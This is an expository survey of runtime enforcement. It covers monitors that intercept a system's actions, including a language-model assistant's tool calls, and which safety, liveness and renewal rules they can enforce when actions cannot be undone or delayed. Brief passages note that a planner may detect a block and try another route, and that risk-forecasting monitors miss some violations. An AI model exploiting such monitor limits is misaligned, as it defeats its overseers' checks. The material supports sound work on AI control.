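# Runtime enforcement of safety properties when released actions cannot be taken back

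## Runtime monitors, safety properties and irrevocable actions

Runtime enforcement is a technique for keeping a running system within a stated rule. A component called the monitor sits between the system and its environment. It checks each action the system proposes against the rule and the history so far, then releases either that action or another in its place. The released action then takes effect. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, describe such a monitor as a "filter" between a system and its environment. Other writers call it an enforcer, a gate, a shield or a safety filter. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files work this way.

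Enforcement is hardest when released actions are final and the monitor must decide on every proposed action immediately. In one example, a car is approaching a stationary obstacle that it must never touch. The component that proposes its actions, called the planner, is usually learned and unverified. Every 0.1 seconds, the planner proposes an acceleration, which is negative for braking. In a second example, a software assistant that runs on a language model sends email and transfers money for its user. The sum of its transfers may never exceed a spending cap, and a revocation rule forbids it from sending any more email once the user has withdrawn permission.

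When a proposal fails the check, the monitor vetoes it and instead releases a no-op (an action that does nothing), a corrected version of the proposal, or a command from a fallback. The fallback is a separately verified behaviour that takes over when no proposal can pass.

### Enforcing, verifying and raising an alarm

The older way to make sure that a system obeys a rule is to prove it before the system runs. Model checking, for example, takes a model of the system and checks whether the rule holds on every execution the model allows. Bollig (2026) points out in *Runtime Verification* that the result is only as good as the model, and that no reliable model exists for a black-box system. Learned planners are close to being black boxes. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) observe in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that a learning system's behaviour is unknown in advance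 and often random, so even a safe planner is hard to prove safe before it runs.

Runtime verification observes the current execution instead of requiring proof over all executions. Its monitor reads the execution step by step and raises an alarm when something has gone wrong. Falcone and colleagues note the usual assumption that such a monitor does not influence the environment at all. That may be good enough for a server log, but in the assistant's case the alarm sounds after the email has left.

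Enforcement also follows a single execution, but it acts before the effect. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* defines a class of mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Schneider stresses that the steps so far are not enough to determine what the program will do next, or what it would have done otherwise. Compilers and theorem provers get that information by analysing the program's text. However, a monitor needs no access to the planner's internals. To get a guarantee, one has to verify the monitor, which is normally far smaller than the planner, and its assumptions about the world, so some of the work still happens in advance. Bollig makes the same point about runtime verification, where offline analysis is used to construct the monitors that later run online.

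### Traces, bad prefixes and the two kinds of property

A trace is the sequence of actions, or of inputs and outputs, that a system produces. One trace of the assistant begins with the user's request, followed by a transfer, an email and the user's revocation. Theorists usually treat traces as infinite. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) represent an execution that ends as one that repeats its final state forever. In this literature, a property is the set of traces that a rule allows.

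Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one must prove about such a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His example of a safety property was that, when two processes share a buffer, the sender never puts a message into a full buffer and the receiver never takes one from an empty buffer.

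The exact definition turns on the point at which a violation becomes beyond repair. A set of traces P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. In symbols, with σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ:

for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that, for every infinite β, σ[..i]β ∉ P.

The literature calls such a finite beginning a bad prefix. Under the spending cap, any trace that ends with the transfer that takes the total over the cap is a bad prefix. A refund the next morning may restore the account, but the rule said "never", and the trace still contains the moment at which the total was too high. (A rule about the balance at the end of the month would be a different rule, with later bad prefixes, and there the refund would help.)

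Schneider gives a small machine that recognises the bad prefixes of a rule that closely resembles the revocation rule. His policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The machine has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program first reads a file. The second state has no transition for a send, so the machine rejects the trace if a send occurs there. The same machine checks the assistant's email if "permission revoked" replaces "file read". It stores one bit, however long the trace becomes, while a monitor for the spending cap stores a running total.

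Alpern and Schneider conclude from the definition that the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and that a safety property can never require something to happen eventually. A monitor depends on the first conclusion, because intervening at the step just before the violation may still prevent it.

P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that lies in P. An example is "The assistant eventually answers every email from the user's landlord." After a year of silence the assistant may still answer, so the silence is not a bad prefix, and a monitor could never identify one proposal as the one that breaks the rule. Many rules mix safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "Answer every email and never exceed the cap", answering every email is the liveness property and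 never exceeding the cap is the safety property.

Pure liveness matters less in practice than this may suggest, because people who ask for something to happen usually have a deadline in mind. Falcone and colleagues call such demands bounded liveness and count them as a form of safety. Schneider's example is a shared resource. The rule that nobody is denied the resource forever has no bad prefix, but adding a maximum waiting time gives it one, which ends when the time runs out. Similarly, a rule that the assistant must answer the landlord within a day is a safety property, but an awkward one for a monitor because inaction breaks it.

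### What a monitor has to satisfy

In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) study programs that read inputs and emit outputs at each step. They list the constraints that an enforcing monitor must meet for such programs. Four of these constraints define the problem for irrevocable actions generally.

A monitor is sound if what it releases never breaks the rule. It is transparent if it releases a proposal unchanged whenever the proposal, added to what it has already released, obeys the rule. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A monitor that passes everything is transparent. Schneider notes that a mechanism enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, and that in the extreme case the stricter policy forbids every execution. An assistant whose monitor refuses every transfer and every email will never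 break the cap or the revocation rule, but it is useless. The corresponding errors are the miss, in which the monitor passes an action that breaks the rule, and the false block, in which it refuses an action that obeys the rule.

Monotonicity means that the monitor can add steps to the released trace but cannot remove any. This models irrevocable actions, such as sending an email with no way to recall it.

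Instantaneity means that each proposal gets exactly one released action, in the same step, so the monitor cannot delay a proposal to wait for more information. One of Schneider's example policies, for electronic commerce, is that a customer should never pay for a service which the seller then fails to provide. A monitor with a buffer could hold the payment in escrow until the service arrived. Under instantaneity, it has to release or refuse the payment immediately, before anyone can tell whether the seller will deliver. Pinisetty and colleagues adopt the constraint because earlier enforcement mechanisms, which block a program or delay its actions, do not suit a system that has to react at every step. Könighofer and colleagues give the same reason for learned controllers in physical surroundings, where the monitor cannot halt the environment while it computes its output.

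### Two senses of "irrevocable"

Two neighbouring literatures use "irrevocable" for different things, which causes some confusion. In runtime enforcement, it means that a released action cannot be taken back. Some real actions can be reversed, and a bank will sometimes reverse a transfer, but a guarantee that holds when nothing is reversible does not depend on such reversals.

In runtime verification, a monitor cannot take back its verdict. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) requires a monitor to accept or reject on the basis of a finite trace, and to reject every continuation of a trace it has rejected. *Axiomatizing recursion-free, regular monitors* (2020) likewise requires a monitor to keep its verdict regardless of what it observes later. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) calls this "verdict persistence", and Bollig's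 notes call it "permanency". For a safety property, rejection is permanent because every extension of a bad prefix is itself a bad prefix.

Irrevocable verdicts and irrevocable actions do not imply each other. A monitor that reads yesterday's log may reach a permanent verdict that the assistant overspent, but too late to prevent the overspending. An enforcing monitor can release an irrevocable action before it has a permanent verdict. As Aceto and colleagues point out, a finite trace can show that a safety property has failed but cannot in general show that it holds. So when the monitor releases an email, the email is final, but the verdict on the revocation rule is still open because the check has established only that the rule is unbroken so far.

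"Soundness" also has two meanings. Aceto and colleagues call a monitor sound if its verdicts never contradict the property, so a monitor that only observes can be sound even when the system violates the property. In enforcement, soundness requires the released actions to satisfy the property.

### Where refusing is enough, and where it is not

When the monitor refuses a transfer, the money stays in the account and the running total does not change, so a cap that was intact before the proposal remains intact. Refusing an email that the planner proposes after the revocation likewise keeps the revocation rule intact. The monitor can refuse indefinitely without breaking either rule, and it does not need to predict anything to do so. Refusal may still be bad for a user who wanted the transfer made, but neither rule takes that into account.

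A car that gets no command keeps moving. If the monitor refuses an acceleration and sends nothing in its place, 0.1 seconds later the car is nearer to the obstacle, at roughly the same speed. Sending nothing is therefore also an action, and it may be the wrong one. The monitor cannot wait until the last step before contact, because by then braking no longer prevents the contact. It has to step in while the state is still viable, which means that some way of driving on from it keeps the rule for ever, whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues criticise much of the enforcement literature for changing the system's behaviour only when the trace would start to violate the rule, which may be too late for a learning system in the physical world.

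The definition of a bad prefix hides the same difficulty. Classical runtime verification, as Bollig describes it, assumes that any sequence of events is possible. Under that assumption, a fast car just short of the obstacle has not yet produced a bad prefix, because there is a continuation in which it stops instantly. A monitor for the car needs a model of the car's mass and brakes to rule out that continuation, whereas a monitor for the spending cap needs no such model.

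Schneider's mechanisms terminate a program that is about to break the policy, and he regards substituting an acceptable step for the unacceptable one as not materially different. This seems right for a program whose only effects are the operations it performs. But terminating the planner does not stop the car, so the substitute step has to work, and nearly all of the difficulty is in finding one that does.

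This difference depends on whether doing nothing obeys the rules from every state the system can reach, not on whether the system is software or a machine. A parked car is safe without commands. Doing nothing stops being harmless for the assistant once someone adds a rule that it must pay the rent by the first of the month, because refusing every transfer then breaks that rule. If the monitor has let the assistant spend up to the cap on other things, the assistant may be unable to pay the rent on the last day without exceeding the cap.

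Anyone who relies on such a monitor therefore needs to know which rules it can enforce when it can neither undo an action nor delay one, and how much delay the check adds to a system that must answer at every step. They also need to know what errors it makes, since a monitor that never misses a violation may do so by blocking nearly everything. The monitor's placement can also fail, because some actions are outside its control. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. The monitor can only observe the user's revocation. It cannot prevent the user from revoking at any time, perhaps just after an email has gone out.

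## Which rules can be enforced when nothing can be taken back

### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider showed that monitors that can only terminate the program can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, restate this result using the truncation automaton. Each time the program attempts an action, the automaton either accepts it and moves to a new state or halts the program.

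The rule that the assistant must close every file it opens shows why only safety properties can be enforced. Once the assistant opens a file, the trace breaks the rule until the assistant closes it. If the automaton halts the program before then, it cuts off a trace that might have become legal, so it is not transparent. If it lets the program continue and the program stops without closing the file, the automaton is not sound. The automaton can avoid both failures only if an illegal finite trace can never become legal again, which is what makes a rule a safety property.

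Ligatti and colleagues prove that truncation automata enforce exactly the safety properties that meet two further conditions. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite trace obeys the rule, and the empty trace must obey it. Earlier work had assumed the second condition. That condition excludes only one safety property, the rule that forbids every trace, including the empty one. No monitor can enforce that rule, because every possible output, including no output, would violate it. The spending cap, the revocation rule and ordinary access-control policies meet both conditions.

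Ligatti and colleagues set out to show that some monitors can enforce more than safety properties. Many security researchers had believed that no monitor could, however it could intervene.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Their stronger machine, the edit automaton, can suppress an action that the program attempts or insert another action into the released trace. These two operations can reproduce all the usual remedies. The automaton accepts an action by inserting a copy of it and then suppressing the original, and it halts the program by suppressing every action from then on.

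An edit automaton gets its extra power by holding the program's actions in a buffer while the program continues as if they had taken effect. Once the trace, including the buffered actions, obeys the rule, the automaton releases the whole buffer in order. If that never happens, only the longest legal beginning of the trace takes effect. Ligatti and colleagues compare this to the intentions files of database systems, which list a transaction's changes so that the database can apply them together once the transaction is complete.

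The technique works for what they call renewal properties. A rule P is a renewal property if

for every infinite σ, σ ∈ P exactly when infinitely many finite prefixes of σ are in P.

A legal trace therefore repeatedly reaches points where the automaton can empty its buffer. An illegal trace eventually stops reaching such points, and from then on the automaton releases nothing. Every safety property is a renewal property, since all prefixes of a legal trace are legal. Some pure liveness properties are renewal properties too, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. Rules about transactions are often neither safety nor liveness, because a half-finished transaction is illegal but can still be made legal, while a corrupted one cannot.

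Edit automata can enforce every renewal property that meets the same two conditions as before, and almost nothing else. The exception is when a trace has only one legal continuation left, which the automaton can work out and release by itself. *Runtime Enforcement Monitors* similarly goes beyond safety, with a systematic method for building monitors with memory. The method also covers "response" properties, which require one event to follow another.

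These results depend on a definition of transparency that ignores time. Ligatti and colleagues require only that a legal input and the resulting output be the same sequence in the end. In earlier work they also considered "precise enforcement", under which the monitor must accept actions in lockstep with the program, but they later set it aside because it went beyond their intuitive notions of soundness and transparency. Instantaneity requires this lockstep. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, giving the example that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see whether the program misuses it and then decide that the email never went out.

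### A payment and its confirmation

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, preprint, July 2026) uses one rule to separate buffering monitors from those that must decide at once. The rule is that every "pay" is eventually followed by a "confirm". Suppose the assistant performs both actions, and confirming means entering the payment in the user's accounts. The assistant can also write notes, which the rule ignores. The table shows how three monitors handle a trace that obeys the rule and another that breaks it.

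| The planner proposes | A buffering monitor releases | A monitor that passes "pay" at once releases | A monitor that blocks "pay" at once releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay, note, confirm, note, note, … | nothing until "confirm", then everything in order | the trace unchanged | note, confirm, note, … (a false block) |
| pay, note, note, note, … | nothing, ever | pay, note, note, … (a miss) | note, note, note, … (rule kept) |

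The buffering monitor handles both traces correctly. A monitor under instantaneity must decide when its only input is a proposal to pay and an empty history. This input is the same for both traces, so either decision is wrong for one of them.

The monitor cannot reliably pass the payment and supply a missing confirmation itself, because no finite number of steps establishes that the planner will never confirm. Even after a hundred notes, the planner may confirm at the next step, in which case the original trace was legal and the monitor should have left it unchanged.

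Buffering fails on some rules that closely resemble this one. In Ray's version, one confirmation covers all earlier payments. If each payment needs its own confirmation, the assistant might pay bill 1, pay bill 2, confirm bill 1, pay bill 3, confirm bill 2, and so on for ever. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first step at least one is always unconfirmed, so the buffered payments are never released. Ligatti and colleagues describe this pattern for a program that opens and closes resources. They show that the rule is not a renewal property and that an edit automaton can enforce it only if there is one resource.

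Buffering also fails when the confirmation depends on the payment. If the seller sends "confirm" only after the money arrives, a monitor that holds the money until then will wait forever. In *Predictive Runtime Enforcement* (2016), Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues point out this kind of deadlock for the rule that an acknowledgement should follow every request. They conclude that the rule cannot be enforced in practice without some knowledge of the system.

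### What is left when the monitor must decide at once

Ray's main theorem generalises the payment example. It concerns a monitor, which Ray calls a gate, that intercepts each tool call of a language-model agent before the call takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or substitutes another action. The gate bases its decision on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes/no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes these answers are always correct. Ray treats fallible answers separately, with statistics.

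A finite trace is a good prefix if some continuation of it obeys the rule, and a bad prefix otherwise. The general form of the theorem is that a sound and transparent gate exists for a rule if and only if the rule is nonempty (at least one trace obeys it), the rule is a safety property, and an algorithm can decide which finite traces are good prefixes. Ray focuses mainly on a narrower class of gates, in which the checker is a finite-state machine with a few stored values and a counter for each recipient. For these gates, a machine of the same kind must be able to recognise the good prefixes.

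One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the recogniser on everything that has taken effect so far. For each proposed action, the gate checks whether the recogniser would still accept the trace with that action added. If so, it releases the action. If not, it releases a no-op and leaves the recogniser's state unchanged.

Suppose the rule caps transfers to any one recipient at 500 euros a day, and the planner proposes transfers of 300, 250 and 200 euros to the same landlord on the same day. The gate passes the transfer of 300. It blocks the transfer of 250, which would bring the total to 550, so the total stays at 300. It then passes the transfer of 200, which brings the total to exactly 500. Such a gate is sound because it never completes a bad prefix, and a trace can break a safety property only through a bad prefix. It is transparent because it blocks no action in a trace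 that obeys the rule.

Conversely, a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. By the definition of safety, some infinite trace x breaks the rule but has no bad prefix, so for every n, some legal trace agrees with x for the first n steps. Now suppose the planner proposes x one action at a time. At step n, the actions the gate has received are also the start of a legal trace. Transparency requires the gate to pass every action of that legal trace, so it must pass the nth action of x. This holds at every step, so the gate releases all of x, which breaks the rule. In the payment example, x is the payment followed by notes forever.

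Ray's version of this step contains a slip. It concludes that x has a bad prefix, but Ray chose x because it has none. The slip matters because Ray defines a gate as sound if it never releases a bad prefix. The payment rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that passes everything would count as sound for it, and the theorem would be false. Ligatti and colleagues instead require every infinite trace that a monitor releases to obey the rule. The theorem holds under that definition of soundness, because the gate's construction already meets this stronger requirement.

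Finally, the gate provides an algorithm for deciding whether a finite trace is a good prefix. The algorithm runs the gate on the trace and rejects the trace if the gate refuses or changes an action. A good prefix has a legal continuation, so transparency requires the gate to pass every action in the prefix unchanged. If the trace contains an action that leaves no legal continuation, soundness requires the gate to intervene at that action or earlier.

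Neither randomization nor substitution gets around the theorem. A randomized gate must pass each action of x with probability one, so it passes the whole of x with probability one. The same argument applies to a gate that can substitute, though Ray notes that a good substitute may still be more useful to the user than a plain refusal.

The theorem gives almost the same class of enforceable rules as Schneider's result, but for a different reason. Schneider's monitors can enforce only safety properties because they can only halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues removed that limit by giving the monitor better ways to respond. Ray's gate can also do more than halt the program. It can refuse one action and let the program continue, or replace the action with another. But when it must decide immediately and permanently, it too can enforce only safety properties.

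The construction depends on the premise that a block has no effect. Ray deletes every no-op from the trace before checking it against the rule, so blocking can never complete a bad prefix and is always safe. The theorem also doesn't account for the time a block takes, or that the planner may detect the block and try another way. For the car, sending nothing is itself an action, so the premise is false, and a rule can be a safety property and still be unenforceable.

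A designer can still enforce the payment rule by giving up transparency and refusing every payment. Ligatti and colleagues mention an earlier definition of theirs, "conservative enforcement", that allows this.

### Rules that a program can check

Some safety properties fail the computability condition. "Never email anyone a program that runs for ever" is a safety property, because emailing such a program completes a bad prefix. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a program runs for ever, so no monitor can enforce this rule both soundly and transparently. Ray presents the condition as a refinement of Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's earlier classification of enforcement mechanisms by what they can compute. The refinement is for a monitor that cannot halt the program it monitors and must handle actions containing unlimited varieties of data, such as names and amounts.

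A rule that is easy to enforce may still be hard to analyse before deployment. For example, a rule writer may want to know whether a rule can ever fire, meaning that it forbids at least one finite sequence of actions. If a typing error has made the rule impossible to violate, the monitor will allow every action, and the error might go unnoticed. A tool that warned of such rules would be useful.

Ray considers a language whose rules have two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero, and proves that no tool can tell for every such rule whether it ever fires. The proof uses a classic result on Minsky machines, simple computers whose only memory is two such counters. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether one ever halts. For any Minsky machine, one can write a rule that imitates it step by step and reaches its "violated" state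 exactly when the machine halts. A tool that could tell whether the rule ever fires could therefore also tell whether the machine halts. The monitor can still run these rules, because it only has to update two numbers at each step.

The problem becomes decidable if the counters can only go up and the rule compares each of them only with fixed numbers. Ray shows that the problem is in PSPACE for a language with these restrictions and a few more that keep its parts independent of one another. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, but may take exponential time.

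Two simplifications make this possible. First, under a cap of 500 euros, all totals above 500 are equivalent, so the analysis needs only finitely many values. Second, whether a recipient can receive more than the cap depends only on the transfers to that recipient, so the analysis can follow one representative recipient, however many the assistant pays.

This smaller language covers many of the rules people want for software agents. Besides caps for each recipient, it can express quotas, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending anything after a revocation. A daily cap also needs a trustworthy clock that assigns each transfer to a day. The language cannot express a cap on net spending, because refunds would lower the total. It also cannot express a rule that one supplier must never receive more than another, because the difference between two rising totals can go down as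 well as up. Allowing such comparisons can restore the power of the two-counter language.

### Using knowledge of the planner

The proof that only safety properties can be enforced assumes that the planner may propose any sequence of actions, including a payment followed by an endless series of notes. If someone can show that this planner never proposes that sequence, the counterexample no longer applies.

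Pinisetty and colleagues build on this idea with a monitor that has two automata, one for the rule φ and one for ψ, the set of sequences that the system can produce. Engineers might obtain ψ from a design model or by analysing the program's code. The monitor still uses a buffer, but a condition called urgency requires it to immediately release what it has seen so far if that already satisfies φ, or if every continuation that ψ allows will satisfy φ at some point. To check this, it tracks the current state of both automata and tests whether the system could still produce a continuation that never satisfies φ.

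One example is a program that writes a file character by character. The file may contain the letters a, b and c and must end with an exclamation mark or a question mark. A monitor with no information about the program has to hold every letter until the final mark arrives. If the monitor is designed for a program that always writes three letters and then an exclamation mark, it can release each letter immediately.

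In a variant, the program may omit the final mark, but only if its second letter is an a. The monitor has to hold the first letter until it has seen the second. It releases both if the second letter is not an a. Otherwise it keeps holding, because the file may never become valid. Ray describes this method as acting "without buffering", which is correct only where the model already determines the outcome. Under instantaneity, a monitor would have no correct way to handle the first letter.

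The method lets "pay" through immediately if, under the model ψ, the planner always confirms later. Keeping the rule then depends on the model rather than the monitor. The soundness condition of Pinisetty and colleagues covers only sequences in ψ, so if the planner does something outside ψ, the guarantee no longer holds, and by then the payment is final. Static analysis may supply a reliable ψ for a conventional program, but there is rarely anything comparable for a learned planner.

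Pinisetty and colleagues also observe that a model of the system doesn't help enforce safety properties, because enforcing them never requires buffering. This is true in their setting, where blocking is harmless. The car's monitor, however, needs a model of the car and its surroundings, rather than of the planner, to enforce a safety property.

Monitors for language models estimate the risk of a violation instead of proving something about every continuation. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) write rules in temporal logic and use a labeller, often itself a language model, to decide which events have occurred. To look ahead, their monitor samples several continuations from the agent's model and counts how many break a rule within the next k steps. When the estimated risk reaches a threshold, the monitor draws a new output, adds a reminder of the endangered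 rule to the prompt, or takes the next output from a safer model. Discarding an output only causes a delay, because a proposed output has no effect until the monitor releases it.

They report that these interventions significantly lower the rate of violations while largely preserving task performance, but they do not claim to prevent violations. By their definition, an intervention only has to avoid raising the predicted probability of a violation. Their soundness theorem concerns the observing monitor's verdicts and assumes that the labeller makes no errors.

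*SafetyDrift* (2026) makes the same kind of forecast with less computation. Its monitor maps each proposed action to a change in a simple "safety state", then uses a Markov model for that type of task to look up the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. If the probability is above a threshold, the monitor intervenes, for example by blocking the action or pausing for human approval. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

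Such forecasts do not make more rules enforceable. Alamdari and colleagues use three verdicts: violated, satisfied, and not yet either. For their example "if a valid invoice is received it must eventually be paid", the verdict after any finite number of steps is "not yet either", because a later payment could still satisfy the rule. No finite sampled continuation can show a violation, so the estimated risk is zero even for an agent that never pays. The rule needs a deadline before a forecast can detect a violation.

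### Putting a bound on "eventually"

In *Prompt Runtime Enforcement*, Anand, Germerie Guizouarn and colleagues (2025) add a deadline to the definition of enforcement for reactive systems, where monitors must meet instantaneity. For rules that are not safety properties, such a monitor can only aim to satisfy the rule eventually, and may put this off indefinitely. They therefore require that the released trace never go more than k consecutive steps without satisfying the rule. They determine for which automata a monitor can meet this bound, show how to build the monitor, and study whether a suitable k can be computed instead of chosen by hand.

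In the payment example with k = 3, the trace fails the rule from the step at which the assistant pays. If the assistant writes notes at the next two steps, the trace has failed for three steps in a row, and the monitor must release a confirmation at the fourth, whatever the planner proposes. The bound settles when the monitor should supply the missing confirmation, but only by changing the rule. Like any deadline, it produces a safety property, here with bad prefixes that end at the fourth failing step. The monitor therefore overrides a planner that would have confirmed at the tenth step, even though that planner obeys the original rule.

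A larger k leads to fewer such interventions but leaves payments unconfirmed for longer. The promise also depends on the monitor being able to produce the confirmation. If the confirmation has to come from a seller, the seller can stay silent for k + 1 steps, so no value of k works once the payment has gone out. Even if the monitor can confirm, it can't just refuse an action at the fourth step, because a no-op would break the rule.

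### Making an action revocable

The remaining possibility is to change the actions. Suppose the assistant may announce a meeting only if it later books a room. A monitor that must release or refuse the announcement at once cannot enforce this rule, for the same reason as with payments. But if the assistant's email tool saves each announcement as a draft, the monitor can let the assistant write the draft immediately but send it only after booking the room. The rule for the final action is then "never send an announcement before the room is booked", a safety property that the monitor can check when the assistant tries to send the email.

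Staging splits an irrevocable action into a cancellable preparatory step and an irrevocable final step. A requirement on what happens after the original action then becomes a requirement on what has happened before the final step. Staging also handles the overlapping payments that the edit automaton could not, because each payment can go out once its own confirmation arrives, without waiting for the others. The payments then go out in a different order from the one the planner proposed, which is acceptable if the order does not matter. Ligatti and colleagues allow for this in their broader definition of transparency, which requires only that input and output be equivalent in a sense the designer specifies.

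No one outside the monitor can see a draft, which is a problem when someone else has to act on it. A seller waiting for money will not respond to a payment in the monitor's private buffer. With escrow, a third party holds the money and tells the seller that it has arrived, so the seller can deliver before the payment is final. But the deposit has its own effect on the outside world, so the monitor needs a rule for deposits too. If a deposit ties up money that the user needs for rent, a later refund may come too late.

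With rollback, the action takes effect first and the system undoes it afterwards. This is equivalent to buffering only if nobody outside the system has seen the intermediate state. An assistant that edits files inside a virtual machine can discard the machine and leave no trace. Ligatti and colleagues mention using virtual machines this way, to run a program's actions but keep them unobservable until they turn out to be valid. But if someone has already read the edited file and acted on it, restoring the old version does not undo what that person did.

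Ligatti and colleagues also name actions that a monitor cannot stage. Some need an outside system to carry them out, such as an email whose reply the program is waiting for. Others depend on time and may have a different effect if the monitor releases them later. For example, an order to buy shares at the current price may go through at a different price an hour later. A monitor may also be unable to release an action on the program's behalf because it lacks a secret key that the action requires.

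Where staging is possible, it delays actions, and the theory of edit automata sets no limit on the delay. The simple buffer holds back the payment and every action after it until the trace becomes legal again. An assistant that needs the result of one of those actions must either wait or work with a made-up result from the monitor. In practice, a designer will set a time limit on the hold. When it runs out, the monitor must either cancel the payment, which may be a false block if the confirmation was about to arrive, or release it and risk that the confirmation never comes.

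## How a monitor corrects an action within the same step

Under instantaneity, a monitor that refuses a proposal must release something else in the same step. Pinisetty and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the replacement in synchronous programs. Such a program runs forever in a fixed cycle. At each step, or tick, it reads its inputs, computes its outputs and emits them.

This cycle rules out halting, because a heart still needs pacing after its pacemaker stops. It also rules out buffering, because the next input is partly the environment's response to the last output. If a monitor holds back a pulse to find out whether the heart needs it, the signals it reads at the next tick come from a heart that received no pulse. The monitor can therefore only edit the event it receives, by releasing a different one in its place.

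The monitor receives each input before the program does and each output before the environment does, and it may change either. It treats the program as a black box and calls it once per tick.

### The five constraints

Each signal is either on or off, so an input x is a string of bits with one bit per input signal, and an output y is a string with one bit per output signal. An event (x, y) is the input and output of one tick. The monitor is a function E that turns the finite trace σ it receives into the finite trace E(σ) it releases. The notation σ ⊨ φ means that σ obeys the rule φ, and σ·(x, y) is σ followed by the event (x, y). Rules must be prefix-closed, which means that every prefix of a legal trace is also legal.

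The first four constraints are already familiar. In symbols, soundness is:

for every σ, E(σ) ⊨ φ.

Monotonicity is:

if σ is a prefix of σ′, then E(σ) is a prefix of E(σ′).

Instantaneity, with |σ| for the length of σ, is:

for every σ, |E(σ)| = |σ|.

Together, monotonicity and instantaneity mean that the monitor answers each new event by adding exactly one event to the released trace.

Transparency is:

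if E(σ)·(x, y) ⊨ φ, then E(σ·(x, y)) = E(σ)·(x, y).

A more common version requires only that E(σ) = σ whenever σ ⊨ φ. Pinisetty and colleagues show that this version is weaker. It stops applying after the program's first mistake, because the proposed trace is illegal from then on. A monitor that blocked one excessive transfer and then refused every later transfer, however small, would still meet it. The stronger version compares each proposal with the released trace, which is always legal, so it still applies after a correction.

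The fifth constraint, causality, concerns the order of events within a tick. The monitor must settle the input before the program computes its output. The formula uses two sets. The set editI contains the inputs that may come next if one ignores the outputs, and editO contains the outputs that may legally accompany a given input. With E(σ)_I for the inputs in the released trace, the constraint is:

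for every σ, x and y, there are x′ ∈ editI(E(σ)_I) and y′ ∈ editO(E(σ), x′) such that E(σ·(x, y)) = E(σ)·(x′, y′).

This formula allows the choice of x′ to depend on y, but the monitor must choose x′ before the program computes y. The algorithm enforces this order. As written, the formula also follows from soundness, monotonicity and instantaneity, since these already force the monitor to add one event that keeps the trace legal.

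### The algorithm

The designer first writes the rule as a safety automaton, a finite-state machine with a starting state q0 and a single violating state qv that the machine can never leave. From each state, every event leads to exactly one next state. The designer then makes a copy, the input automaton, by erasing the outputs from every transition. In the copy, one input may lead to several states, depending on which output follows.

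At each tick, the monitor is in some state q of both automata and does the following:

1. It reads the input x from the environment.
2. It checks whether x can lead from q to a state other than qv in the input automaton. If so, it keeps x. Otherwise it picks a replacement from editI(q), the set of inputs that pass this check. The result is x′.
3. It calls the program with x′ and reads the output y.
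4. It checks whether (x′, y) leads from q to a state other than qv in the full automaton. If so, it keeps y. Otherwise it picks a replacement from editO(q, x′), the set of outputs that pass this check. The result is y′.
5. It releases (x′, y′) and moves to the state to which that event leads.

The monitor cannot get stuck at step 4, because an input passes the check at step 2 only if at least one output can legally accompany it. The monitor changes an input only when no output could make the tick legal. Under the revocation rule, for example, it always passes on the user's revocation, since doing nothing is a legal response. In step 5, it updates its state with the event it released, so a proposal that it corrected does not affect the record.

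### A trace with a forbidden input

Pinisetty and colleagues illustrate the method with a rule they call S1, which covers two input signals, A and B, and one output signal, R. Under S1, B must never occur together with A or with R. The input 10 means that only A is on, 01 that only B is on, and 11 that both are.

The automaton for S1 has two states, q0 and qv. The events (11, 0), (11, 1) and (01, 1) lead from q0 to qv, and all others lead back to q0, so editI(q0) is {00, 01, 10}. After the input 01, only the output 0 is admissible, while after 00 or 10 both outputs are. The first three ticks in the table follow an example by Pinisetty and colleagues, and the fourth adds a forbidden output.

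| Tick | Input from the environment | Input passed to the program | Program's output | Output released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 01 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 01 | 01 | 1 | 0 |

At tick 2, no output could make the input 11 legal, so the monitor replaces it with 10 before calling the program. The program's output of 1 is therefore a response to 10. At tick 3, the event (01, 0) is legal given what the monitor has already released, so transparency requires the monitor to pass it unchanged. The weaker version of transparency would have let the monitor change it to (10, 0), because the environment had already broken the rule at tick 2. At tick 4, the input is acceptable but the output is not, so the monitor turns R off.

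Two separate monitors, one for inputs and one for outputs, could not enforce S1, because the second half of the rule relates an input to an output. A monitor that receives only R cannot detect whether B is on, so it would have to turn R off at every tick to be safe.

The guarantee covers the released trace, which contains the inputs as the program received them. At tick 2, A and B occurred together in the environment, and the monitor only prevented the program from receiving them together. The designer may want this if the signals are commands, such as two buttons that a user should not press at once, but if they are measurements, the monitor has given the program false data.

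### When no correction exists

The algorithm needs at least one legal event to choose from at every tick. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that a monitor meeting all five constraints exists if and only if the automaton satisfies this condition:

for every state q ≠ qv, there is an event (x, y) that leads from q to some q′ ≠ qv.

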